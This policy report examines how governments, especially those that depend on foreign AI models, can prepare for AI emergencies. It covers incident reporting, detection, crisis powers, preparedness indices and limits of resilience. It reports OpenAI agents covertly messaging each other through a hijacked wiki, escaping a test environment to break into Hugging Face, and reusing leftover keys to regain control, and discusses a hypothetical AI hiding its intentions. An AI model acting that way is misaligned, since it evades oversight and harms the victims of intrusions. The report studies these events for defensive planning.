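OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered this before any regulator did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

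### Do foreign developers have to report incidents?

A developer knows its own model best, so the earliest warning should come from the developer. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed a law that requires them too. Most other reporting rules apply to the organisation that suffers an attack.

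| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does it cover a foreign developer's internal tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for those that signed the code, depending on the harm | Disputed |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | For some incidents, but California need not warn other countries |
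| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 | Hospitals, power companies, data centres and other important organisations | First warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 | No, the victim reports |
| India's 2022 cybersecurity directions | Companies, data centres and public bodies | Six hours | No, the victim reports |

Britain also makes the victim of a cyber incident responsible for reporting it. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend this duty to large data centres and IT service companies.

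The AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, but lawyers disagree about how it applies to unreleased models. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's duty to report incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was never released. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the incident.

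*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues for a broader reading of the Act, under which it may cover models that a company only uses internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to reach that conclusion, but finds the exemption for scientific research a complicated obstacle. The Hugging Face case may be easier to bring under the Act than most because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to a family that OpenAI had already released. An incident involving only an unreleased model would be harder.

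It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be before a reporting deadline applies. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when. The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and nobody has shown that the wiki posts did any measurable harm. A model can therefore behave alarmingly without clearly triggering a deadline.

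Even a clear duty to report would not have produced a warning in time. Companies that signed the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so it could have reported on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, and still met the deadline. Such reports help regulators learn from an incident, but a country under attack needs a warning within hours, while a model's involvement is still only suspected.

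Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents and access to models, ordering corrections, and fining a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Formal cases could open in December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A smaller country that passed the same law would have less influence over developers, who could more easily leave its market.

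### Warnings between governments

Nuclear safety offers a precedent. On 28 April 1986, workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station detected radiation from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union announced the accident only that evening. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

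No equivalent exists for AI. The nearest thing is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, whose signatories commit themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems essential and says they should build on existing arrangements for cyber incidents. But it only recognises the value of stronger arrangements for sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It sets no deadline, names no office to receive alerts and provides no penalty for failing to report. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth.

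The Dutch government's list of signatories includes nine governments, among them Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports a Canadian list of six that was open to new signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, and the United States, China and Google are on neither. The call could still help if the signatory companies give each government a phone number and agree on what an alert should contain. An alert should at least cover which systems the model has reached, whether the developer has stopped it, and which addresses and accounts it used, so that others can search their own records.

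Intelligence partnerships are faster, and Britain heard about the December cryptography findings through one, but most countries don't have such a channel. A dependent country can look for a partner that has one, perhaps through a regional agency, and should offer its own findings in return.

A public database can't replace these contacts. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI made its role public. Such databases are better for studying how often incidents happen.

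### Detecting an attack without the developer's help

Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident from its own instruments. The equivalent for AI is mostly ordinary network monitoring. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without any information from OpenAI, when a language model sorting its security alerts flagged a suspicious pattern.

Hugging Face then tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The first models it tried, which were hosted frontier models, refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. A national cybersecurity agency should also do so, since it may be working for several victims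 at once and would not want their passwords on a foreign company's servers.

A single victim may see only an unusual login, so the agency is more likely to recognise a wider attack if hospitals, data centres and internet providers send it records in the same format. It also needs a public reporting line whose staff treat odd behaviour as worth investigating even when nothing has been stolen. Without one, the owner of a disused website who finds thousands of strange posts on it might have nobody to tell.

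Investigators will often have to act before they know who or what is attacking. On 16 July Hugging Face could tell that an automated system had carried out the attack, but not whether it ran on a hosted model or open weights. Hugging Face could block the attack without knowing this, but would need to know it to ask the right developer to stop the attack.

### Who decides, and with what powers?

The government should name a lead body before an emergency. The national cybersecurity agency is usually the natural choice at first, because an AI incident will probably look like a cyberattack. If the incident disrupts hospitals or electricity, the national crisis centre should take over, with the agency advising it. AI specialists should work in both bodies rather than in a new ministry for AI emergencies, which would have fewer contacts with the people who run power stations.

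The official on duty needs clear instructions about when to act. OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to stop the test, and in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize how significant the agents' communication was. The attack on Hugging Face then began on a Saturday. A government could decide in advance that an unexplained automated attack on two essential services at once is enough to wake a minister, even without proof that AI is involved.

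A government that has no authority over a foreign developer's computers may still have authority over machines in its own country. An AI agent abroad might rent servers in Frankfurt or Mumbai, or use a hijacked computer there. Officials should be able to order a local data centre to preserve records, let inspectors in and disconnect a particular customer. They also need to know which companies own the data centres and whom to call at night.

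Some countries already have parts of this authority. British ministers can have the communications regulator order a provider to suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security. For emergencies that existing laws can't handle, the Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make regulations that lapse within 30 days. A 2025 Japanese law allows the authorities to monitor certain cross-border internet traffic and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks.

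Governments can abuse the power to disconnect networks. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests or conflicts. A shutdown can also stop defenders from getting software updates and people from reaching emergency services. The law should favour disconnecting one machine or customer over a whole network, set a short time limit and require an independent review afterwards.

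### Isolating systems and working by hand

Staff can isolate a hospital or water company quickly only if they know what will stop working. A laboratory may depend on an outside company to transmit results, and a door lock may depend on a cloud service. Operators should list these connections, decide the order in which to cut them, and rehearse the cuts during a quiet period.

Ireland's health service had to work on paper without much preparation in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led it to shut down its IT systems nationwide. The attackers supplied a decryption key within a week, but the service needed about four months to restore nearly everything. A hospital's plan for working on paper should therefore cover months as well as the first few hours.

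Manual work can also create a shortage elsewhere. After a ransomware attack on a London pathology company in June 2024, hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual. They used more type O blood, which is safe for most patients, and the health service had to appeal for donors. An exercise that only practises filling in paper forms would probably not reveal such a shortage.

People coordinating the response need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected network. When the Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a nationwide outage in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, and some could not call emergency services. The company's engineers struggled to reach one another because they used the same network. Canada's main telecoms companies later agreed to help each other in such emergencies. A government can give key staff phones on a second network,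 and radios in case both networks fail.

### Informing the public and recovering

The first public account will be incomplete. Hugging Face said in its notice that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and told users to replace their access credentials and check their accounts for unusual activity. A government should likewise tell people what to do, what it does not yet know and when it will next report. It should agree beforehand on how broadcasters can confirm that an announcement is real, since criminals may send fake emergency instructions. Battery radios are also worth including in household advice, since many people in Spain and Portugal relied on them during the April 2025 blackout.

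Recovery is harder when an attacker may have left something behind. OpenAI repaired its server on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to build a message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found security keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain control. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected systems. A government should expect critical operators to rebuild from clean backups, replace every exposed credential, and monitor systems closely for several weeks after services return.

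A government will also need to know what caused the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A foreign government can't compel an investigation at the developer's offices, but it can preserve evidence on its own territory and make cooperation a condition of public contracts. Küsters compares independent investigation of AI incidents with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights.

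### Four published plans

Most published plans come from the United States and assume the government can influence the developer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, examines whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting past a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Working through specific scenarios is a good method for any country. But the warning signs in all three appear first at the developer, so a country that depends on foreign models would have to start its plan later, when the effects become visible at home.

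*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, presents managing AI risks as a way to support American leadership in AI. This reasoning also applies to countries that mainly use AI rather than develop it. Without a plan, a government may respond to one incident by banning every foreign model, including those its hospitals use. It has less reason to do so if it can isolate a single service.

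Jackson, the RAND researcher who treats resilience as a national advantage, makes a strong case for spending on recovery but says little about who should do what in the first few hours of an emergency.

Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny come closest to addressing cross-border emergencies in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). They want the US government to make its own assessment of the worst threats from advanced AI and prepare defences with a coalition of allies. Allies would gain access to information they can't collect alone. But the plan depends on American willingness to share, which can change within weeks, as the September dispute over British testing showed. The plan also offers little to countries outside the coalition, and attackers can still use computers in those countries against coalition members.

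A dependent country could combine the scenarios from Convergence Analysis with Jackson's emphasis on recovery, and treat help from a coalition as a bonus.

### What exercises have revealed

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through how they would respond and share information. This exercise and a second one that September led to a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains what companies can report and what CISA will do with the information. Reporting is voluntary, so the playbook works best for companies that already want to cooperate.

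In a more extreme exercise run by RAND, participants acting as senior American officials faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. Their choices depended heavily on whether they attributed it to a state, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own. The Hugging Face case suggests that this uncertainty is realistic and could last for a week, even when the developer is a well-known company. Plans should therefore list measures that make sense whichever of these is responsible, such as isolating control systems.

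An exercise helps only if someone acts on the results. Britain's Exercise Cygnus showed in 2016 that the country was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. Each lesson from an exercise should have a named owner, a budget and a date for a repeat test.

The July timeline would make a good exercise for a country of any size. On the first day, a local company reports an automated intruder. On the fourth, two hospitals see the same stolen credentials, and on the seventh, an American developer says its agents may be responsible. Each day, the players decide what to disconnect and whom to tell. A second round could leave out the developer's disclosure.

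### AI in national risk registers

A risk register lists the emergencies a government thinks it should plan for, usually with estimates of their likelihood and impact. It influences which exercises are held and who gets funding. Britain's *National Risk Register* concentrates on sudden emergencies, and in 2025 the government discussed AI mainly in a separate analysis of chronic risks. China's revised national emergency plan of 2025 mentions AI safety alongside more familiar dangers.

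Treating AI only as a chronic risk is no longer adequate, since the Hugging Face attack unfolded in days. Governments already have plans for power cuts, hospital cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, and those plans remain useful whatever the cause. It makes more sense to add AI as a possible cause to each plan, and check which assumptions fail, than to create a single "AI emergency" entry, which would be too vague to plan for.

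The assumption most at risk is probably that mutual aid will be available. A hospital that loses its systems normally sends patients and samples to its neighbours, and a small country borrows specialists from abroad. Hundreds of AI agents could attack many hospitals or several countries at the same time, leaving nobody with capacity to spare. The register should include at least one scenario in which every region needs help at once, so each can work out how long it could manage alone.

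## How can a society's preparedness be measured?

A government can score its country's preparedness from published data, or test it directly, for example by switching off a model and timing the recovery. Scoring covers a whole country with little effort, but nobody knows whether the scores predict how the country would cope with an AI emergency. Direct tests give stronger evidence but cover less. Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts to be uneven and largely untested. They also argue that individual organisations tend to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely.

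### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

The framework that Gandhi and colleagues published in September 2025 measures vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Incident-response teams count towards coping capacity, and training more security specialists counts towards adaptive capacity.

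To choose indicators, assessors pick a risk, work out the chain of events that leads to harm, and look for something measurable at each step. Suppose the risk is an AI-assisted attack on hospitals through a known software flaw. The attack does more damage if hospitals can't work without computers, succeeds where they haven't installed the patch, and lasts longer if few specialists can help. The prototype's indicators for these three factors are internet use, patch adoption rates and the number of security professionals.

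Good data are hard to find, so some indicators are loose substitutes for what assessors want to measure. A trial assessment of Australia used the number of software developers on the site GitHub, 1.8 million, in place of the number of security professionals. It also included a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave to the national plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

The Australian results also show that a high ranking can be misleading. Australia is in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, yet only 15 per cent of its government bodies reported meeting the required security practices in 2024. It ranks second in the world for responsible handling of dangerous biological research, but its score is only 50 per cent and it does not require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

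Other figures are ambiguous. About 30 per cent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with 20 per cent across the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Australian businesses may suffer more attacks, or they may be better at noticing them.

The prototype covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. It has no indicator for dependence on a foreign-built model, although Gandhi and colleagues describe how dependence on foreign technology has already harmed Australia. Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days in 2021, which disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike cost the country more than A$1 billion. A country that relies on foreign-built models should add an indicator for that dependence when it uses the framework.

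### How weights can reverse a ranking

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine their indicators into a total score. Combining them requires deciding how much each indicator counts, and that decision can determine who comes first. In this invented example, every indicator runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services that can run without a foreign-built model (vulnerability) | 80 | 40 |
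| Hospitals that passed an emergency drill (coping) | 40 | 80 |
| Security training places filled (adaptation) | 50 | 60 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 56.7 | 60 |
| **Total with half the weight on the first indicator and a quarter on each of the others** | 62.5 | 55 |

Country A scores higher whenever the weight on services is greater than the weight on drills plus a quarter of the weight on training. Someone who mainly fears losing access to a model would choose weights that favour A, while someone who mainly fears attacks on hospitals would choose weights that favour B. To settle which weights are better, they would need to know how much the preparation measured by each indicator had reduced the harm from past AI shocks, and there have been too few shocks to tell.

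An average can also hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a country that scored 100 for services, 0 for drills and 100 for training would average 67 and rank above both A and B, even though none of its hospitals had passed a drill. Publishing the indicators separately is safer.

### Scoring companies that deploy AI agents

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to assess how the decisions of companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else's ability to withstand failures. A company increases vulnerability by putting agents into critical services and giving them wide authority. It increases coping capacity by letting customers stop an agent quickly and see what it did, and adaptive capacity by reporting incidents and paying outsiders to find flaws.

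The researchers defined 16 indicators and applied them to 21 public documents from Microsoft, using 306 search terms to find relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helps sell products, as with security tools and agent identity controls. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as fixed red lines, emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. Many critical risks fell into "sensitive" categories that led to an internal notification instead of a ban.

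Counting mentions would have been misleading. Risk thresholds had the most matching passages of any indicator, 25, and error correction had 15, yet firm commitments on both were among the gaps. The study covers only Microsoft and measures only what it discloses, so the company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. Simons and colleagues have not yet checked whether a second reader would classify the passages the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. The indicators are still useful as questions a ministry can ask a foreign supplier before signing a contract.

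### Did a pandemic index predict deaths?

COVID-19 is the best available test of whether national preparedness scores predict outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, just before the pandemic, used public information to score 195 countries and ranked the United States first. Its six categories are prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and inequality.

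The index did poorly in early tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths (the correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). By 2022, most published tests had found that the index failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022).

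Some of these tests were done too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between scores and death rates in the major EU countries and Britain. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. We would expect a negative correlation if preparation helps.

Reported deaths are also a poor measure, because well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. Governments had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, but *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators, 2022) estimated that 18.2 million more people had died than would have without the pandemic. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* (Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues, 2024) later put the figure at about 15.9 million.

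### The dispute over uncounted deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people and rich countries have more of them. For each of 183 countries, they calculated this ratio:

Comparative mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died at the American COVID-19 rate

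A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country's age structure would suggest. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the correction for age and −0.39 after it. When the researchers also allowed for national income, each five extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

That result used excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the link disappeared. For countries with low scores, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. The researchers suspect that the other two sets of estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths, and cite a study of bodies in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the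 official count. They may be right, but nearly all the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical models, so how one judges the index depends partly on which model one believes. Three of the study's eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the organisation behind the index.

Better death estimates did not settle the argument. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME's data, for 177 countries, but looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of them died. After adjusting for factors such as age, income and altitude, they found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either outcome. They did find that higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented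 40 per cent of infections. Four of the same researchers later argued, in Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024), *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, that such tests must account properly for national income.

Two later studies responded to these problems in different ways. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe their 2025 analysis, which adjusted for income and corruption and treated islands separately. A non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. For islands, the score made no difference, probably because closing the border mattered more.

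In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the guesswork by limiting their sample to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they compared rich countries only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, and the sample included few poor countries. Still, the result suggests that the index mostly distinguishes rich countries from poorer ones, which a government could do without the index.

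Ledesma and colleagues found that the risk environment was the only category associated with lower mortality under every death estimate they used. Boyd and colleagues also found it important, as did Jang and colleagues. An AI preparedness index that counts strategies, agencies and laws could therefore miss much of what matters, including whether the government works well. It would also be harder to check than the pandemic index, because there is no AI equivalent of a death count. Countries that look hardest for AI incidents will report more of them and may appear worse prepared as a result.

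### What direct tests can show

A direct test measures performance instead of documents. Even Australia's figure of 15 per cent comes from a survey in which government bodies rated their own security, so it is not a direct test.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timed switch to a fallback | Whether a service stays within its impact tolerance, and how much work still gets done | An event that also stops the fallback, or a model that stays available but gives wrong answers |
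| Patching speed | How long known flaws stay open | Flaws nobody has reported, and equipment nobody has listed |
| Red-team exercise, in which hired experts attack a system | Whether skilled attackers can get in, and how soon staff notice | Routes the team did not try, and attacks on many organisations at once |
| Emergency drill | Whether officials can reach each other and make decisions, and what runs short | Exhaustion and staff shortages after several weeks |

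A real break-in can reveal several weaknesses at once. In early 2023 a red team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered a federal agency's network through an unpatched web server. The team promptly told its contacts there about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch, and its defenders did not notice the wider intrusion for about five months. A survey asking whether the agency had a patching policy and a monitoring team would probably have recorded that it had both and missed these weaknesses.

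Failing a test is more informative than passing one, because a red team that gets in has proved that a break-in is possible, while one that is kept out may have lacked time or skill. Repeating a test increases confidence only slowly. A service that switches to its fallback ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate of about one in four. Tests should be unannounced where that is safe, since staff who know the date can prepare for the test instead of for a real emergency.

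Whether a country holds exercises is a weak measure of preparedness on its own. Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the index's indicator for exercises and excess deaths. The index relies on public information, which may show that an exercise took place but not how hard it was or whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed.

Direct tests work best for sudden shocks. Nobody can run a drill for the slow loss of entry-level jobs, so a region needs ordinary statistics to track it. Trust is also easier to measure with a survey than with a direct test.

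### What a region could publish each year

A region could start with six figures, published separately and without a total score:

1. The share of essential services that depend on a single foreign-built model or provider.
2. The share that switched to a fallback within their impact tolerance in an unannounced test, and how much of their normal work they completed.
3. The share of critical systems still unpatched 14 days and four months after a fix for a serious flaw became available. Four months is the short end of AISI's estimate of the adaptation buffer.
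4. The share of red-team exercises in which the attackers reached their target, and the typical time before staff noticed.
5. The share of problems from the previous year's drills that a repeat test showed to be fixed.
6. The share of residents who say they would follow official instructions in an emergency.

Nobody has shown that these proposed measures predict how much harm a region would suffer. But each one identifies something a government can repair, which a place in an international ranking often does not.

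A poorer country could test a random sample of services. If it tests 30 and half pass, the true pass rate could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower, so a small change from year to year could be due to chance. Testing 100 would narrow the margin to about 10 points. Regions should publish totals but keep the names of failing hospitals confidential until they have fixed the problem, because attackers can also read the report. They should also use the same definitions every year, and say when a figure has worsened because inspectors found systems missing from earlier lists.

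## Where does resilience stop being enough?

Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as ransomware or payment fraud. It is weaker when one successful attack could kill millions of people, or when an AI system is more capable than the people who planned for it. Researchers disagree about how likely the second case is, and about whether governments should restrict AI development to avoid it.

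### The case for putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because companies, professions and regulators change slowly.

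Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events on which to base an estimate. They therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. Most of the resilience measures they list meet this test, including early warning systems, incident reporting, technical expertise in government and support for a free press.

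Releasing open models, giving defenders wide access to AI and spreading authority among several regulators would help if AI is a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these measures could make it harder to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They would pursue the measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

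Some people who reject the premise that AI is a normal technology still accept much of the policy advice based on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this advice may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal, since it is dangerous for defenders to slow down while their adversaries speed up.

The main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan call this brittle in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the controls fail, and a country that neglected its other defences faces all the new attackers at once.

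They also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone can download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. The two researchers admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful (teenagers could once bring down leading shopping sites) and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk today. They acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which governments find harder than giving orders to a few companies.

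### When attacks grow faster than defences

Critics reply that some attacks are cheaper to make than to withstand. A simple model helps to show when this matters:

Expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × damage from each success

Suppose criminals attack a country's hospitals 100 times a year, 20 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The hospitals then adopt a defence that blocks 90 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded.

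| | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 100 | 20% | $20 million |
| With the defence | 100 | 2% | $2 million |
| With the defence, after a tenfold rise in attempts | 1,000 | 2% | $20 million |
| Without the defence, after the same rise | 1,000 | 20% | $200 million |

If attempts rise tenfold, the hospitals suffer as much harm as they did before the improvement. The defence is still worth having, because without it the harm would be ten times as great. A doubling of attempts similarly offsets a defence that blocks half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a hundredfold rise offsets one that blocks 99 per cent.

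Defence can also reduce the number of attempts by making them less profitable. A full attempt on AISI's simulated network with one of Anthropic's models costs $85. At that price, an attacker who succeeds 20 per cent of the time breaks even if each success brings in $425. If better defences cut the success rate to 2 per cent, each success has to bring in $4,250. That may protect a village clinic, but it will not discourage an attacker hoping for a large ransom.

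The best reply to the objection is to add layers of defence. A second barrier that independently blocks 90 per cent of the remaining attacks would bring the harm in the third row down to $2 million. Good backups would reduce it further by making each successful attack less damaging. The second barrier provides this much protection only if it is independent of the first, because an AI that finds a flaw common to both would defeat them together.

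Averages are less useful when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to release a dangerous pathogen, and defences stop each one 99 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 10 per cent. With 100 groups, it is 63 per cent. A society can't wait to learn from the first success, so it has to rely mainly on prevention.

Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that governments can help prevent biological attacks without restricting AI, by making the necessary materials, equipment and skills harder to get. But this depends partly on suppliers in other countries. The case for withholding a model's most dangerous biological abilities, even for a few months, is therefore stronger than the case for withholding its ability to find software flaws, which defenders also need.

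### A system more capable than its defenders

An emergency plan covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. An AI system that plans better than they do could look for dangers they missed, and behave well until it was ready to act. On this view, the only safe time to intervene is before such a system exists.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous AI advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Because the members would not trust one another, each would need ways to check that the others were complying.

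Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI pursuing the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. Organisations give new technology more authority only as it proves reliable, so a system that badly misreads its instructions should fail at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help.

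The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this reply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, although nobody had given them authority there. A gradual handover of responsibility does not protect against a system that takes access for itself. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and ordinary measures such as replacing credentials and rebuilding servers worked.

That success is only weak evidence that resilience would work against a system far more capable than those agents. Exercises can't settle the question either, because a human red team can't simulate an opponent cleverer than any human. Resilience might still limit the damage or give people more time to respond, but nobody can test whether it would be enough.

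Narayanan acknowledges a limit of this kind in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". One example he gives is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. So his disagreement with those who want a halt is largely about whether such a discontinuity is coming, and how soon.

### Does resilience excuse reckless release?

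A developer could cite resilience to justify releasing a dangerous model, arguing that society should be ready for it. The developer would save money on safeguards, and hospitals and banks would pay for the extra defences.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman raised a similar worry about cars, arguing that drivers protected by safety rules would take more risks. Cohen and Einav (2003) later found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. This is only partly reassuring, because careless drivers risk their own lives, while careless AI developers mostly endanger other people.

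Supporters of resilience can fairly reply that they do not propose abandoning safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers, and they favour transparency rules for developers. Leaving hospitals undefended to keep pressure on developers would also hurt patients rather than developers, since attackers will get capable models from somewhere.

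Governments can reduce the danger by accepting defences as a reason to release a model only if those defences have been tested. A developer who says hospitals can cope with a new model should have to show how many have installed the relevant patches and passed a simulated attack. Plans to do so should not count. Few countries that depend on foreign models could impose this rule alone, but a large market such as the EU could, and smaller countries could write it into public contracts.

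### Who bears the harm that remains?

Rich countries may become resilient while poorer ones suffer most of the damage. The rich countries' resilience could even add to that damage by diverting attackers to poorer countries.

Suppose a rich country and a poor one each face 500 attacks a year, and 20 per cent succeed, or 100 in each country. The rich country then improves its defences until only 2 per cent succeed there. If the attackers keep the same targets, the rich country suffers ten successful attacks a year and the poor one still suffers 100. If 400 of the attacks on the rich country move to the poor one, the rich country suffers two and the poor one 180, which is 80 per cent more than before even though the poor country's defences have not changed.

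Some attackers will not move to poorer victims, because those victims usually have less to steal. But language barriers protect poorer victims less than they once did, because a model can now write a convincing message in Swahili or Bengali.

Repeated attacks can also hold back development. A group of small banks might try to build a local digital payment system, lose money to AI-assisted thieves and give up. A foreign company could then sell the region a well-protected system, and local engineers would never learn to build or defend one.

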